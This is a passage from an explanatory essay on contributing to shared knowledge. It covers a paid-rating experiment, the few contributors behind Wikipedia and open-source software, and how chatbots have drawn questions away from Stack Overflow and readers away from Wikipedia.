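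Without payment, players rated 35% of their rides. A small bonus for each rating, whatever the rating was, raised this to 70%. The players who rated more often when paid also rated more accurately. On average, the ferries' true speeds explained 44% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 20% for players whom the bonus did not influence. In a simpler game with levers instead of ferries, the figures were 65% and 31%.

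The bonus changed who did the rating but didn't make anyone more careful. Tchernichovski and colleagues used simulations to estimate how many rounds the ratings would take to settle half of the choices between two ferries. The estimate was about 80 rounds with paid ratings and more than 500 with unpaid ones. If every rating had been perfectly accurate, it would have been 9 rounds with paid ratings and 20 with unpaid ones. The larger number of paid ratings would therefore have roughly halved the time by itself, and the rest of the improvement came from their greater accuracy.

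The most eager raters seem to have scored too generously. Players who gave higher scores on average were less accurate, and this accounted for about 27% of the differences in accuracy between players in the ferry game, compared with only about 1% for skill at estimating quantities. The pattern remained when the researchers made extreme scores take longer to enter, which suggests that it wasn't just due to lazy players giving everything a high score.

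Players who read the ratings without contributing were more accurate than players who always contributed, while those who ignored the rating system were, if anything, slightly less accurate. A group that pays for ratings should therefore look for raters among the people who already use them. It should also expect to keep paying, since players who responded to the bonus gave 803 ratings while it was offered and 276 when it wasn't.

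These players had already taken the ferry, so the bonus only had to get them to report what they knew. Paying reluctant people to search might work less well, because they could claim the money without looking very hard. The players also had no reason to favour one ferry over another, whereas a restaurant owner paid to write reviews would have a strong reason to praise his own restaurant.

### Few contributors and many readers

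Wikipedia and open-source software have grown very large without paying most of their contributors. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, the encyclopedia had more than 65 million articles and nearly 250,000 volunteer editors when it turned 25 in January 2026. It received nearly 15 billion page views a month, or about 60,000 for each editor.

Open-source software also depends on a small minority of programmers. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in 2024 that rewriting the most widely used open-source programs from scratch would cost about $4 billion, or $8.8 trillion if every firm that uses them had to write its own versions. About 5% of the programmers created 96% of this value.

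Such projects can survive because they need only a few people to do each job. Suppose one reader in 10,000 is willing to correct a mistake in an article. The chance that at least one reader is willing is 99% if 50,000 people read the article, but only 10% if 1,000 do. Readers who don't correct anything take nothing away from anyone, and most of them are not free riders in the sense used here, because they have nothing to add that the group needs.

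The few who contribute often have private reasons. Correcting a date takes a minute, and a programmer who fixes a fault for her own work loses little by sharing the fix. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued in 2002 that programmers also contribute to open-source projects to show future employers what they can do.

Recognition can motivate people even when it doesn't lead to a job. In a field experiment on the German-language Wikipedia, published in 2017, Jana Gallus gave symbolic awards to randomly chosen newcomers, which raised the number still editing the following month by about 20%. *Visibility of Contributors and Cost of Information* (Samak and Sheremeta, 2013) found that naming all contributors raised contributions in a public goods game, even though players looked at the names less than 10% of the time when they had to pay to see them.

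Private reasons for contributing don't lead people to do every job that needs doing. OpenSSL, a program that protected a large share of the world's websites, had only one full-time developer in 2014, when researchers found a serious security flaw in it. Checking old code is tedious, and few people notice when it is done well.

Readers can also be a reason to contribute. When China blocked Wikipedia in October 2005, the Chinese-language edition lost most of its readers and many of its writers. Contributors outside mainland China could still use it, but a 2011 study by Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that they cut their contributions by about 43% on average. If they had treated other people's contributions as substitutes for their own, they would have written more to make up for the missing writers.

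Pee surveyed 323 Wikipedia users in *Community's Knowledge Need and Knowledge Sharing in Wikipedia* and found that those who saw a greater need for knowledge among other users felt less tempted to leave the work to others and were more willing to contribute. The survey measured only stated intentions, but it supports Wikipedia's practice of listing the articles that readers have requested.

### When people ask a chatbot instead

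Much of chatbots' knowledge came from these archives, and chatbots now draw some visitors away from them. When a programmer posts a question on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, anyone can find the answer later, but a chatbot's answer is private. If the exchange with a chatbot produces something new, it stays in that conversation, even though nobody meant to withhold it.

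Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs measured ChatGPT's early effect on Stack Overflow in a 2024 study. They compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was then of little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites. The remaining posts did not receive better votes, and experienced users also posted less, which suggests that the decline was not limited to trivial questions.

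The number of questions has since collapsed, from more than 100,000 in the month ChatGPT came out to fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. Unless over 96% of the earlier questions were trivial, some useful ones must have disappeared too. ChatGPT didn't cause the whole drop, since the number of questions had already been falling for years, and many users blamed unfriendly moderators.

The public loses nothing when someone asks a chatbot instead of posting a question, if the chatbot correctly repeats an answer already in the archive. Some discussions have also moved to other public sites, and an AI agent that can run a program may easily find the cause of a fault again. The loss is greatest when an answer is new and hard to find a second time, such as the cause of a fault that appears only on unusual equipment after months of use. We can't tell from counts of questions how many such answers people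 now keep to themselves.

Wikipedia has lost much less. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, which it attributed partly to search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly. Liang Lyu and colleagues found in 2025 that popular new articles lost more views and edits after ChatGPT's release if they resembled what the chatbot could write. The drop in views matters because China's block of Wikipedia suggests that many editors want readers.

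Contributors may also resent companies that profit from their work. When Stack Overflow agreed in 2024 to supply its archive to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, some users tried to delete their answers. In the experiment in *Paying with your information*, people gave less money to a public good when someone who contributed nothing made a large profit from it, but they were just as willing to give personal data. The result for personal data may not apply to people who write answers, since handing over data takes almost no work.

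AI companies' programs also cost Wikipedia more to serve than human readers do. The Wikimedia Foundation said in April 2025 that automated programs accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic, because they request many rarely read pages that its servers don't keep ready. The foundation sells large users faster, more reliable access to the same articles, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among its customers. Some of the heaviest users therefore help pay for the servers while everyone else still reads for free, but this gives volunteers no new reason to write.
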